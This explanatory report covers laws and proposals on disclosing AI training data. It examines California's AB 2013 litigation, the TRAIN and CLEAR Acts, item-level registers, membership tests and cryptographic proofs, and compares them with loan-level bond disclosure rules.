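xAI's opening brief called the ruling "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. California answered in July that the law advances "an important governmental interest" in transparency, as Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a supporting brief from the free-speech institute at Columbia University, which argued for a relaxed test where a law helps accurate information about products to circulate.

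At the hearing on 18 November 2026, Judge Danielle Forrest raised the main difficulty when she asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The three judges' questions are weak evidence of how they will rule, and the court had published no decision by 28 November. Bernal has paused the rest of the case, and developers must still post their summaries.

### How much detail an American law could demand

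California's defence of the law may limit the state's ability to enforce it. Its lawyers have told the court that the law requires only high-level descriptions. If the state later sued a developer over a vague summary, the developer could cite that position in response.

A stricter law, such as one requiring disclosure of individual works, would change the strength of the three arguments. Precise fields would weaken the vagueness complaint, since Bernal relied on the list of topics, but they would also make it easier for a developer to identify a particular secret it had to publish. Under *Central Hudson*, the state would probably have to justify the extra detail by showing that people needed it. The SEC could argue that pool averages hid risk layering from investors. Lawmakers could make a similar case for disclosing the names of crawlers, because website owners need them. It would be harder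 to show that consumers need to know the exact mix of a developer's data.

Another recent Ninth Circuit ruling suggests that judges may allow part of a disclosure law and block the rest. In November 2026 the court let California require companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked the rules on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. By loose analogy, it may be easier to require a developer to count its own tokens than to state who owns every page it scraped. But emissions figures rarely give a company a competitive advantage, so the ruling offers little guidance on trade secrets.

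A law could also let developers file sensitive details confidentially with a regulator. That would address xAI's complaint that AB 2013 provides no way to protect such details, but rightsholders and customers would not see them.

Congress could make the dispute moot by overriding AB 2013, even if the law is constitutional. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones, including any that compel disclosure in violation of the First Amendment. But an executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and AB 2013 was still in force at the end of November 2026.

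## Proposals for disclosure work by work

Under the EU's template and California's law, an author cannot find out whether a developer trained on a particular book. One U.S. Senate bill would let copyright owners subpoena this information, and another would make developers file a notice of each registered work they used. There are also designs for public registers and search services. No legislature appears to have enacted any of these proposals, and the federal bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends on 3 January 2027.

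Copyright owners currently have to rely on indirect evidence that their works were used in training. *AI, Copyright and Data Transparency*, a 2026 article by Rita Matulionyte in a University of New Hampshire law journal, gives the example of the New York Times, whose complaint against OpenAI discussed the training data of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because OpenAI had released nothing about GPT-4's. Owners can demand a developer's records during a lawsuit, but many cannot afford one, and some would rather sell a licence.

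### A subpoena for the owner's own works

The U.S. Senate's *Transparency and Responsibility for Artificial Intelligence Networks Act* (2025), or TRAIN Act, would let owners get this information without filing a lawsuit. PPC Land's *Congress introduces subpoena rights for AI trained content* reports that the bill follows procedures for internet piracy cases, in which a court clerk can order an online service to identify a user accused of infringement. It would work like this:

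1. Someone who owns an exclusive right under a copyright, or that person's representative, applies to the clerk of any federal district court.
2. The applicant swears to a "subjective good faith belief" that the developer trained on at least part of one of the applicant's works. The applicant also swears to use the records only to protect those rights.
3. If the papers are in order, the clerk issues the subpoena. No judge weighs the evidence first.
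4. The developer must "expeditiously" hand over copies of the works it used, or records that identify them with certainty. This covers portions of works, but only the applicant's own.
5. The applicant may not pass the records to anyone else without authorization or consent.
6. If the developer does not comply, a court will presume that it copied the work unless it shows otherwise. The usual remedies for ignoring a subpoena also apply.
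7. A court may punish an applicant who acted in bad faith.

The threshold is low, because the owner only has to honestly believe that the developer used one of her works. That belief also seems to entitle her to the records on everything else she owns, so a publisher that suspects a developer of using one novel could learn about all its books.

If a developer refused, the court would presume copying, not infringement, so the developer could still argue fair use, the American exception for certain unlicensed uses. A developer confident of that defence might prefer the presumption to opening its records, though it would still risk the ordinary penalties.

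The bill also doesn't require developers to keep records. Matulionyte quotes research reporting that company lawyers tell developers to "mine everything and then destroy the training material". An ordinary subpoena covers only what the recipient has, so a developer that deleted its data might comply fully by handing over nothing. The records also don't have to show where the developer got its copy, even though a book may be available from both a licensed site and a pirate one.

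Representatives Madeleine Dean and Nathaniel Moran introduced a House version of the TRAIN Act in January 2026, according to IP Update's *TRAIN Act targets transparency in generative AI training practices* (2026). BillTrack50 lists both the Senate bill (*TRAIN Act*) and the House bill as in committee, and neither appears to have reached a vote.

### Notices filed with the Copyright Office

The *Copyright Labeling and Ethical AI Reporting Act* (CLEAR Act), which Senators Adam Schiff and John Curtis introduced in February 2026, would require developers to report without waiting for copyright owners to ask. As a House member, Schiff had proposed a similar duty in the *Generative AI Copyright Disclosure Act of 2024*, which lapsed with that Congress. The CLEAR Act appears not to have advanced since its introduction.

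A developer would send the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office, a notice containing a "sufficiently detailed summary of each copyrighted work" in its training dataset. The EU's law uses almost the same words but requires a summary of the training content as a whole. If the dataset is public, the developer would also supply its web address. The Register would put every notice in a free online database. Notices would be due 30 days before a developer released a model or used it commercially, even inside its own company.

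IPWatchdog's *CLEAR Act Would Establish Notice Requirements for Copyrighted Works* (2026) describes the bill's definitions as designed to give it a large scope, but the definition of a copyrighted work covers only works registered with the Copyright Office and certain older sound recordings. American law protects a work from the moment its author writes it down, so most blog posts and many articles are copyrighted but not registered, and developers would not have to report them.

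The act would take effect 180 days after enactment, and the Register would then have another 180 days to write the rules on what a notice must contain. Developers releasing models before the rules appeared would have to file notices without knowing the required form. Notices for all older models would be due 30 days after the rules appeared.

Enforcement is the bill's weakest part. A copyright owner may sue if a developer used her work without filing the notice, but the notice is how she would learn of the use. Without it, she can sue only if she has other evidence. A subpoena under the TRAIN Act could supply that evidence, so the two bills would be more useful together.

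The court could impose at least $5,000 for each failure to file, up to $2.5 million a year for each developer, payable to the Copyright Office. If each omitted work counted as a failure, 500 omissions at the minimum penalty would reach the cap, and further omissions that year would add nothing. If each model counted as one failure, the minimum for leaving out a whole library would be $5,000. The court could also award the owner her legal costs, which matters to a small publisher, and order the developer to stop using the work until it filed. The cap would not limit that order, which may be a more serious threat than the fines when a model is already on sale.

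### New York's bills

New York's A6578 is closer to passing, but it would not require companies to identify individual works. As amended in January 2026, the New York State Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Training Data Transparency Act* (2025) calls for a "high-level summary" covering the same twelve topics as California's law. It adds that a company must tell employees and contractors if it builds a model substantially from their data. MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* describes the bill as more detailed than California's law, but the January list of topics was no more detailed.

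A later version passed the Assembly on 5 May 2026 and the Senate on 4 June, according to FastDemocracy's *A 6578*. Governor Kathy Hochul has until the end of the year to decide and appears not to have decided by early December. The January version set a first deadline of 1 January 2027. If that date stands and she signs late, developers would have only days to meet it.

On 20 November, Governor Hochul vetoed a different bill that would have required AI services to warn users about inaccurate answers. *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (Campbell, 2026) reports that she called it "inflexible" and thought it might violate free-speech protections because it covered artistic content. The free-speech objection fits A6578 less well because that bill concerns facts about a product, though xAI has raised free-speech arguments against California's similar law.

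A stalled New York bill, A8595, came much closer to loan-level detail, though only for journalism. It would have required developers to post information about the text, audio, video and data they took from news publications, and allowed publishers to sue for damages, according to the New York State Assembly's *A08595 Summary*. *New York's stalled AI bill would have blurred the line*, a commentary from the Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, objected that developers would have had to account for every web address they used.

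### The British debate

The British government has considered similar duties without committing to any. Its consultation, which closed in February 2025, suggested that AI firms might have to disclose specific works and datasets, identify their crawlers, keep records and answer some requests for information. The consultation drew more than 11,500 responses, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke. The government's preferred policy at the time was to let developers train on copyrighted works unless the owner opted out.

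Parliament then argued over whether to require transparency by law, and compromised by requiring the government to publish a report (Fairhurst 2026, *UK Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence published*). A week before the report appeared, the House of Lords called for mandatory disclosure of training content and rejected a commercial exception for text and data mining, according to HSF Kramer's *UK government report on copyright and AI concludes more evidence is needed*.

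The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (18 March 2026) dropped the opt-out plan as its preferred policy and left every option open. According to the law firm Wiggin, it proposed that government and industry develop best practice on training data, which might inform a later law. British law does not currently require developers to disclose the works used to train a model. Voluntary practice seems unlikely to get developers to disclose individual works, since developers in the EU omitted even the list of websites that a mandatory template required.

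### A register with one row per item

The nearest technical equivalent to a loan file is *MILD* (Minimal Item-Level Documentation), a proposal sent to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in response to the 2023 executive order on AI. Each book, article or image would have its own entry with up to 11 fields, including the title, the author, the page where the developer found the item, the date of collection and the legal basis for taking it. Developers would have to list third-party material but could leave out their own.

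Two of the fields hold codes computed from the item. The checksum, usually 64 characters long, is an exact fingerprint that anyone with an identical file can reproduce. The content code can also match similar files, because standards such as ISCC give them similar codes. The owner of a work could therefore search the register for it without the developer publishing the text.

An EDGAR car-loan file has the same basic structure, with one row per asset and standard fields. The SEC tried to make borrowers hard to identify, but a register of works is useful to owners only if they can recognise what is in it.

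A query service would keep the list private. An owner would submit a title, a web address or the work itself and learn whether the dataset contains it. Shen and colleagues put such yes-or-no answers one level above general descriptions on their scale of disclosure. Matulionyte mentions two public examples, Have I Been Trained?, which searches the LAION image collections, and a tool from *The Atlantic* that searches LibGen, a library of pirated works. Both work only because the collections are public. For private data, owners would have to rely on the developer's answer.

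A developer could make its register harder to alter unnoticed by publishing a checksum of the whole file on the day it released the model. Anyone allowed to inspect the register later could then detect a change, but not an entry the developer had left out from the start.

### Copies that do not match

A simple search can miss a work that is in a dataset. Developers strip menus and formatting from web pages, and scanned books contain misread letters. Changing a single comma changes a file's checksum, so the checksum of a publisher's e-book would rarely match that of the developer's copy.

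A better method compares overlapping runs of words. A 1,000-word article contains 996 runs of five words, and changing one word in the middle alters five of them. The score for two texts is the number of distinct runs that appear in both, as a percentage of the distinct runs that appear in either. The table applies this method to an invented article, assuming that no run occurs twice and that any surrounding text is unrelated.

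| Text in the dataset | Same checksum? | Runs shared | Similarity score | Share of the article present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | Yes | 996 | 100% | 100% |
| One word changed | No | 991 | 99% | 99.5% |
| 20 words changed, well apart | No | 896 | 82% | 90% |
| 300-word excerpt alone | No | 296 | 30% | 30% |
| The same excerpt inside a 2,000-word post | No | 296 | 11% | 30% |

A service that reports only scores above 80 percent would find the first three and miss both excerpts. Measuring how much of the article is present would treat the two excerpts alike, but a low threshold would also catch reviews and ordinary quotations. The TRAIN Act covers works "or any portion thereof" and sets no minimum length, so, read literally, it includes a single quoted sentence. A workable law would need to set a threshold and a standard method of comparison, or each developer would choose its own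 threshold and method.

Filtering raises a separate problem. Suppose a crawler copies ten versions of an article, and the developer deletes nine as duplicates, including the one from the publisher's own site. A search by the publisher's web address would find nothing, although the model learned from the text. A developer may also copy a novel, reject it in a quality check and never train on it. It could then truthfully say that it had not used the novel, even though the copying itself may infringe copyright.

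A precise disclosure would distinguish the works a developer collected, those it kept and those it used to train a particular model. The TRAIN Act covers only works used for training. The CLEAR Act covers works in a dataset used "in connection with" training, which probably also excludes discarded copies.

### Objections and replies

The most common objection is scale. LAION-5B, an image collection that Stability AI used, has 5.85 billion entries. A register with 500 bytes for each would take about 2.9 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, so finding the information to record is a bigger problem than storing it. Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages, records each page's address and the time of the copy, but usually not the author, title or licence. People can add these by hand, but Matulionyte notes that this is slow and expensive, and that much of the licensing information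 volunteers have added to datasets is wrong.

Her reply is to record the information when someone first collects the item. Whoever compiles a dataset would describe each item, and whoever trains a model would log how the data was processed. Both would pass their records to the company selling the model. This should work for new data but does little for collections that have already changed hands several times. Some developers also never hold the data, because they train on others' servers and receive only the resulting model.

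Ownership is even harder to establish, because an author may have died, sold the rights or never signed the work. Matulionyte concludes that confirming the rights to every item in a large dataset is essentially impossible. But the developer needs to know who owns a work only if it has to contact the owner or certify that it has permission. With a subpoena or query, the owner comes forward and identifies her own work. The CLEAR Act falls between these cases because the developer must work out which items are registered, but the Copyright Office's catalogue lists titles and claimants rather than searchable texts.

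Developers also object that work-level lists would reveal their methods. The MILD proposal claims to protect trade secrets, and it does keep licensed texts out of public view. It protects the selection of web pages much less effectively, because its entries include the pages' addresses. Even without the addresses, a competitor with its own copy of Common Crawl could compute the same checksums and see which pages the developer had kept. Matulionyte answers that a developer loses little by naming a dataset its rivals can already download, and that trade-secret law does not protect secrecy whose only purpose is to avoid lawsuits. Her argument is strong for public datasets but does not cover how developers filter them, which may be the valuable part. A private answer about one owner's works would reveal far less.

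A public register could also expose people whose photographs or personal pages appear in it. MILD's designers see the source addresses as a way to find and warn those people, but strangers could use the addresses to find them too. That is another reason to prefer private answers for data about individuals.

Matthew Sag, Pamela Samuelson and Christopher Sprigman opposed such disclosure altogether, arguing to the Copyright Office that training is fair use, so owners have no legitimate interest in knowing about it. Matulionyte accepts that the case for disclosure to owners would fail if that became settled law, but points to recent rulings that leave owners some control, particularly over pirated copies. An owner would also need the information to test whether a particular use was fair.

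Matulionyte's own proposal is a general duty to be transparent, with an industry code that lists ways to meet it. A developer could publish a dataset, have it certified, or combine a summary with answers on request. Copyright owners could complain if the chosen method gave them too little information. She also proposes a simpler way to license works, and protection from damages for developers who make reasonable efforts to comply.

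Protecting developers from damages addresses the fear of lawsuits that has encouraged vague summaries, but it would also remove some of the money that makes a small owner's claim worth pursuing. Letting developers choose among disclosure methods is riskier, because they could choose the one that reveals least, and the owner would have to show that the answer was inadequate without seeing the data.

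### What one small publisher would learn

Suppose a publisher has 40 novels and has registered 25. A developer has:

- trained on the full text of nine, of which six are registered
- trained on one chapter each from two more registered novels
- copied another four registered novels, then filtered them out before training

It never touched the other 25.

| | Notice under the CLEAR Act | Subpoena under the TRAIN Act | Query service |
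|---|---|---|---|
| What the publisher does | Searches a public database | Files a sworn declaration with a court clerk | Submits its novels |
| Novels it would find | 6, or 8 if the rules count excerpts | 11 | 0 to 15 |
| When it could find out | Up to 30 days before release | Once it suspects the developer of using a novel | Whenever the service is open |
| Who else would know | Everyone | Nobody, without permission | Depends on the design |
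| If the developer conceals a novel | The publisher must find other proof before it can sue | A court presumes copying if the developer refuses to answer, but a false answer may go unnoticed | Depends on the law behind the service |

The query service might find none of the novels if it compares only checksums, 11 if it recognises excerpts, and 15 if it also covers material the developer collected and discarded. The subpoena is more predictable, but the publisher must approach each developer separately and swear that it suspects the developer used its books. The publisher might also need permission to tell its own authors what it learned, because the bill is unclear about whose consent would allow the records to be disclosed.

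The notice takes the least effort and could arrive before the model is released. It would not cover the three unregistered novels, but the publisher could avoid such gaps in future by registering everything. Missing notices are harder to deal with, because the publisher could not tell whether a developer had left out a novel or never used it.

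## Which features of loan disclosure carry over to training data

Bond investors also struggle to tell what a loan file leaves out, but they have more ways to find out than a publisher searching a register of works. The table compares two sets of loan rules and the two AI laws now in force on the same six questions.

| | Registered American bonds | European bonds | EU AI Act | California's AB 2013 |
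|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who discloses? | The issuer, with data from originators | The issuer, or the bank that pledges the bond | The developer | The developer |
| To whom? | Anyone, on EDGAR | Investors and supervisors | Anyone, on the developer's own site | Anyone, on the developer's own site |
| In what detail? | A row for every loan | A row for every loan, with coded reasons for gaps | Size bands, large public datasets and the top scraped domains | A "high-level summary" of twelve topics |
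| Who checks? | The issuer, a certifying executive and sometimes an independent reviewer | The repository checks completeness, and buyers must do their own checks | The AI Office may check that the developer completed the template | No named body |
| What if the data is missing or false? | A firm may have to buy back loans | The ECB can refuse the bond as collateral | A fine of up to 3 percent of turnover or €15 million | Up to $2,500 per violation, under another law |
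| What is the main way out? | A private sale | Few, since private deals need the templates too | Late or vague answers | Vague answers |

The AI laws differ from the loan rules most in how much detail they require and in whether anyone with money at stake reads the disclosures. Nobody appears to have tried the loan rules' features on training data, so any view of how they would work there is inferred from how they have worked in finance.

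### Six features of the loan rules

#### Detail on every item

Loan-level data helped buyers of car-loan bonds because weaknesses on the same loan compounded each other, and pool averages hid how often they occurred together. Where they rarely did, the data made no measurable difference. Item-level detail is therefore most useful to readers who need to know how traits combine.

A business customer may need to know how categories of training data overlap. Suppose a developer reports that 2 percent of its text is Polish and 10 percent is medical. A Polish hospital cannot tell whether Polish medical text makes up 2 percent of the data or none of it. The hospital would learn even less from the EU template, which asks for languages and broad size bands but no shares. A table that showed shares by language and subject would answer the question without listing individual documents.

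A copyright owner does need a record of whether her own work is in the training data. In a Hungarian publisher's case against Google, Advocate General Szpunar, an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice, considered the questions about training hypothetical because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained its Gemini models on the publisher's articles (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026). He accepted the questions about the chatbot's answers, since Gemini had presumably used the articles to produce them. His opinion does not bind the Court, but if the Court agrees, a publisher that cannot show its work was in the data may get no ruling on whether the training was lawful.

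Such rows would require a standard for matching altered copies. They would also require developers to record where each item came from, which opponents say is impossible. In June 2026 California lawmakers were again considering AB 412, which would make developers identify the copyrighted works they trained on. Joe Mullin argued in Techdirt's *California's AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026) that the bill requires information that often does not exist. Home-mortgage issuers made a similar complaint about Schedule AL. The complaint is strongest for data that developers collected years ago. The ECB lets banks omit some fields for older loans, and a training data law could similarly apply in full only to material collected after a set date.

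#### One standard file in one public place

The standard car-loan files on EDGAR made outside research possible. The EU template for training data summaries, a six-page word-processing document with many narrative fields, standardizes the questions but not the answers. Blankvoort and colleagues found that the templates developers completed varied so much in form that comparing them took much more work.

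An unofficial dataset, *EU AI Act — AI training-data transparency*, is meant to fix this. It has one row for each field a developer answered and converts the size bands into numbers. Blankvoort and colleagues recommend an official central website with an online form, which would make the dataset unnecessary.

California would need to amend its law, but it has a precedent in the public register of data brokers that Shen and colleagues describe. These firms, which trade in personal information, pay an annual fee towards the register, and the state's privacy agency has taken action against some that failed to sign up.

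A machine-readable format is probably the easiest feature to copy. On its own it would do little, because sorting vague answers with software does not make them precise.

#### A reader with money and skill

Buyers of car-loan bonds had a reason to read the data because they could demand more interest for weak loans, while some other bondholders did not want to study it. This supports writing a rule for readers who will act on the data.

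California wrote its training data law for consumers. Shen and colleagues doubt that consumers can use the disclosures, since American home buyers already face 50 disclosure forms and few people absorb a privacy policy. They would rather equip journalists, academics and nonprofits to interpret the data for everyone else. The AI Accountability Lab already does this work, but it depends on foundation grants, whereas investors profit from spotting bad loan pools.

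Collecting societies and large business customers are probably the closest equivalents to the investor. Collecting societies could turn a finding into licence fees, and business customers can write conditions into a contract. Rival developers also have the skill to read the disclosures. In the United States, a competitor can sue over a deceptive product claim, as POM Wonderful did over Coca-Cola's claims about pomegranate juice. But an AI developer whose own summary is vague has little reason to sue a rival and invite scrutiny. Lawmakers who want motivated readers would have to give them a right to act on what they find, as the TRAIN Act would give copyright owners.

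#### Independent checking

False mortgage data showed up most clearly when compared with county and credit bureau records, which the sellers did not control. Auditors of training data would likewise have to compare a developer's claims with records kept by someone else.

Neither AI law requires this, though the Commission can act on complaints and on "qualified alerts" from a panel of independent scientists, according to Mondaq's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*.

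Some outside records can help check what a developer discloses. A website's server logs visits, so its owner can check whether a developer's crawler came, if the developer has named the crawler. Publishers have copies of the licences they sold, and Common Crawl's archives show which pages each version contains. A useful rule would make developers name the crawler and the Common Crawl version, and would give an auditor access to the training data itself. None of these outside records would reveal a book that a developer downloaded from a pirate site and never mentioned.

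#### Disclosure as the price of access

European banks quickly filled in the ECB's disclosure forms because they needed to borrow against their bonds. American home-mortgage issuers never returned to the registered market, partly because they could sell privately. Making disclosure a condition of a benefit seems to work when firms have no good substitute for that benefit.

On paper, both AI laws already make disclosure a condition of release. But during the EU rule's first months, OpenAI's GPT-5 family, Google's Gemini 3 line and Mistral's 3-series were all released in the EU without a meaningful training data summary, according to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025). If a bank sent no loan data, the ECB only had to decline the bond, whereas a model without a summary stays on sale until the Commission intervenes.

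To copy the ECB, a government would need to be able to withhold something developers want. Public agencies could refuse to buy models that lack a complete disclosure file. Lawmakers could also limit the EU's copyright exception for text and data mining to developers that publish one, though that would require changing the copyright directive. Neither idea has a track record.

#### Tiered access for sensitive details

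Restricted websites give buyers of private American mortgage bonds finer detail than the SEC's public files would, but shut out everyone else.

The EU template and California's law provide only for public disclosure, so details too sensitive to publish go unreported. American courts have improvised a form of restricted access. Shen and colleagues cite a case in which a judge let copyright owners inspect OpenAI's training data, but they warn that an inspector without technical training might search only for exact wording.

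A tiered rule for training data could work like this:

- The public sees crawler names, dataset versions and totals by language and subject.
- Each owner gets a private answer about her own works.
- An auditor who has promised confidentiality can examine the full data.

This would address much of xAI's objection that a developer cannot mark anything as secret. It would also create a new dependence on the auditor, which can work badly when the firm under review pays for the review, as happened with rating agencies before 2008.

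### How firms avoid disclosing

Bond issuers avoid disclosure mainly by selling privately, and the evidence for this is plentiful. Developers have more possible ways to avoid disclosure, but there is evidence for only some of them.

| Way out | Why it works | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|
| Private bond sale | Schedule AL covers only registered deals | Documented: private home-mortgage deals continued after registered ones stopped |
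| Late AI summary | A model can go on sale before anyone enforces the duty | Documented: 46 models without a summary on the latest count |
| Vague AI summary | A general answer fills the field | Documented: no developer had listed its scraped domains by August 2026 |
| Internal use | The AI laws are aimed at models that reach the market or the public | The gap is in the laws' wording, with no known case of a developer using it to avoid disclosure |
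| Withheld release | A model that never reaches the EU or California owes them no summary | No known case tied to these rules, and xAI published a disclosure and sued instead |
| Separate data collector | The duty falls on the developer, which may know only what the collector recorded | Reliance on outside collections is common, but no evidence shows that developers do it to avoid disclosure |

Avoiding disclosure rules does more harm in AI than in securitization. The buyer in a private mortgage deal usually still receives loan data, so only the public loses access to it. When an AI developer files a vague summary of its training data, nobody outside the company gets the information.

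A filing can also become less precise if it isn't updated. OpenAI uses its GPT-6 Astra summary to cover all later releases of the model, whereas a bond issuer must file new loan data for each deal.

Developers can also disclose too much. After American food makers had to label sesame as an allergen, they reported it as an ingredient more often, because listing it was less risky than missing it. Developers' statements in California that their data may include copyrighted material are similarly safe, and an author learns nothing from them.

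### Where the analogy fails

Bad loan data eventually shows up in how the loans perform. A borrower whose income the lender invented is more likely to stop paying, and investors see the missed payment in the next report or in the money they receive. A language model's performance doesn't reveal false disclosures in this way. The model works equally well whether a novel in its training data came from a licensed copy or a pirate site, and it doesn't fail if the published summary of that data is false.

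The lack of a signal also makes training data rules harder to evaluate. Neilson and colleagues could test whether interest rates predicted defaults better after the SEC's rule. Training data summaries have no obvious outcome to measure, which is one reason researchers grade the documents themselves.

Some falsehoods do come out, through lawsuits, employees or a model that repeats a passage word for word, but only by luck.

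The analogy also breaks down because a text, unlike a loan, can legitimately exist in many copies. A mortgage has one borrower, one house and normally one current owner, so a loan that appears in two pools is evidence of a mistake or fraud. The same news article may appear on a hundred websites, in an archive and in quotations, each slightly different. The question "Did you train on this article?" can therefore have several true answers. A developer may have skipped the publisher's page, as the opt-out required, and still trained on a copy found elsewhere.

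### Testing a finished model

No event comparable to a loan default reveals what a model was trained on, so researchers look for weaker evidence. A membership test measures how well a model predicts each word of a text. Models tend to predict text from their training data slightly better than other text, so unusually good predictions are some evidence that the model was trained on the text. Most of these tests need the probabilities the model assigns to each word, which the developer may not provide.

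*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 18 tests for whether a text was in a model's training data, using OLMo 2, a family of models whose training data is public. Each test's score is the chance that it ranks a random training text above a random text from outside the data, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Two tests tied for the best average score, 0.68. One of them was among the simplest, a method that compares the model's predictions with how far an ordinary compression program can shrink the text.

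The test scores also reflect differences between texts other than whether they were used in training. Scores moved by as much as 0.42 when the two groups of texts no longer matched on traits such as quality and date. A publisher that compared its old articles, which the developer might have used, with new ones it could not have used might therefore detect only their difference in age.

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, avoided this problem with an experiment. They formed 7,814 pairs of similar documents and randomly chose one document from each pair to add to one stage of OLMo 2's training. They compared the resulting model with the original, which had seen neither document. Even with this comparison, which no outsider could make, the main test detected only 3.8 percent of the documents the model had seen once, at a threshold that wrongly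 flagged 1 percent of unused documents.

The test would serve a single author poorly. Suppose a developer used 100 of an archive's 1,000 documents. The test would correctly flag about 4 of the 100 and wrongly flag 9 of the other 900, so more than two-thirds of its flags would be false. Refinements raised the catch rate to 31.4 percent at best, but the version that achieved this needed the perfect comparison model and a separate threshold for each kind of text.

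Training on a collection of texts is easier to detect than training on a single text. The test needed 13 matched pairs for an 80 percent chance of detecting, at the usual 5 percent significance level, that the model had trained on the group. It needed 14 pairs with a reference model retrained from the same recipe, but 87 with an earlier public version of the model. Repeated texts are also easier to detect, and the test caught most papers that the model had seen between four and eight times. A publisher with a large catalogue could therefore detect training on its work much more easily than a novelist with one book. The publisher would still need similar texts that the developer certainly had not used, and a close reference model, which is hard to build when the recipe is secret. The experiment covered only one small model.

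Near-copies cause a different error. In *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used 200 groups of near-identical news articles and models further trained on such news. They tested whether a given article was in a model's training data, with the test set to flag articles wrongly 1 percent of the time. When a model had been trained on a near-copy but not the article itself, the test wrongly flagged the article 99.7 percent of the time. Removing close duplicates and retraining did not solve the problem.

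The same tests were very good at detecting that some version of an article was in the data. That may be enough for a copyright owner who only needs to know that her text was copied, whatever the source. Detection does not show whether the developer ignored her website's opt-out or used a licensed copy.

Two other methods avoid some of these difficulties. Data attribution estimates which training examples shaped a model's behaviour, and researchers can use it to look for datasets that a developer failed to report. As Shen and colleagues point out, researchers first have to know which datasets to look for. Owners can also plant "canaries", unique invented passages, in their work and later test whether a model has learned them. Canaries give much clearer evidence, but only if owners plant them before a crawler copies the work and the developer's filters don't remove them.

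### Proving what happened during training

Cryptography could let a developer prove a claim about its training data without publishing the data. The developer first makes a "commitment", a short fingerprint that ties it to one exact version of the dataset. It then produces a zero-knowledge proof, a certificate that it ran a stated computation on that version. Anyone can check the certificate without seeing the data.

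The proof takes far more computation to produce than to check. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) report in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that one system needs two to four minutes to prove a single step of fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. The models had 3 to 13 billion parameters, and the fine-tuning method changed only a small added part of each model. The proof took about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At that rate, 10,000 steps that take under an hour to run would take two to four weeks to prove. Full pre-training updates the whole model on far more data, and no system appears to have proved it at commercial scale.

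Some designs reduce the computation by proving less. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) tests whether a committed model reaches the performance its developer claims on inputs that an auditor chooses, so the computation needed does not grow with the number of training steps. Xia and colleagues estimate a proving time of 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model on a 512-token text, by adding up timings for separate parts of the computation on artificial data with the dimensions of real models. Such a proof shows how well the model fits the auditor's inputs, but not that the developer used no other data.

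Two designs come closer to what a disclosure law needs:

- ZkAudit, which the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes, has a developer commit to its dataset and model and prove that one produced the other. Auditors can later ask for any calculation on the data, with a proof that the answer is right. An auditor might, for instance, ask how many items lack a licence.
- *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a proof that a developer used only data that met a stated policy. It publishes fingerprints and keeps the examples private.

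Both still have the weakness that Tricolor exposed in loan files. A proof can tie a model to a file, but it cannot show that the file is accurate. If a developer labels a pirated book as licensed and then commits to the dataset, every later proof will be valid even though the label is wrong. Fingerprints, like checksums, also miss slightly altered copies of a banned work.

Developers could use less demanding methods that give weaker guarantees. Secure hardware can certify which data entered a training run if people trust the chip's maker. An auditor can also rerun parts of the training from saved versions of the model, which gives statistical evidence rather than proof. For now, the most practical rule would probably require only a commitment when training starts, which takes little work by comparison, and let an auditor check the data against outside records later.

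### Three gaps, and the comparison with food labels

Shen and colleagues compare training data laws with American food labels, which many advocates of AI transparency treat as a model. They identify three gaps between what such laws promise and deliver.

The specification gap is the mismatch between a law's purpose and the information it requires. The EU AI Act requires the training data of high-risk systems to be "sufficiently representative", but a description of the data cannot show whether it meets that standard. Representative data is also neither necessary nor enough for a fair model, because a developer can give some examples more weight during training. The loan rules matched information to purpose more closely. Congress said the disclosures should let investors do their own checks, and the SEC chose the required data fields to serve that purpose.

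The enforcement gap is the difference between what a disclosure law requires and what companies do. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that 48 percent of sampled products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture later stopped random sampling, and the FDA won only two court injunctions over misleading labels between 1998 and 2008. Consumers have no federal right to sue over a label. Shen and colleagues conclude that a data law needs one responsible agency with adequate resources, and penalties proportionate to the violation. They also advise against requiring facts that nobody can verify. Applied strictly, that advice would leave few facts about training data to disclose, so paying for audits seems better.

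Accurate disclosure does not by itself change what firms do. Readers must also understand the information, have an alternative and put enough pressure on firms. Alternatives are scarce in AI, where most developers train on as much of the web as they can get. A customer who objects to copyrighted training data may find that every capable model uses it.

Bond buyers could choose another deal or ask for more interest, yet in the American car-loan market disclosure changed prices more than conduct. Judging by the European loan data, making firms compile records they had never kept may also narrow the impact gap, a possibility the food comparison does not cover.

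### Reporting to shareholders

Another proposal is aimed at investors in AI companies, who already have money at stake. In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) propose adding AI disclosures to the reports that listed companies file with the SEC. Strauss and O'Reilly (2025) also wrote in a shorter article, *AI Isn't a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure*, that AI "needs a prospectus", but the proposal concerns the company's business rather than each model.

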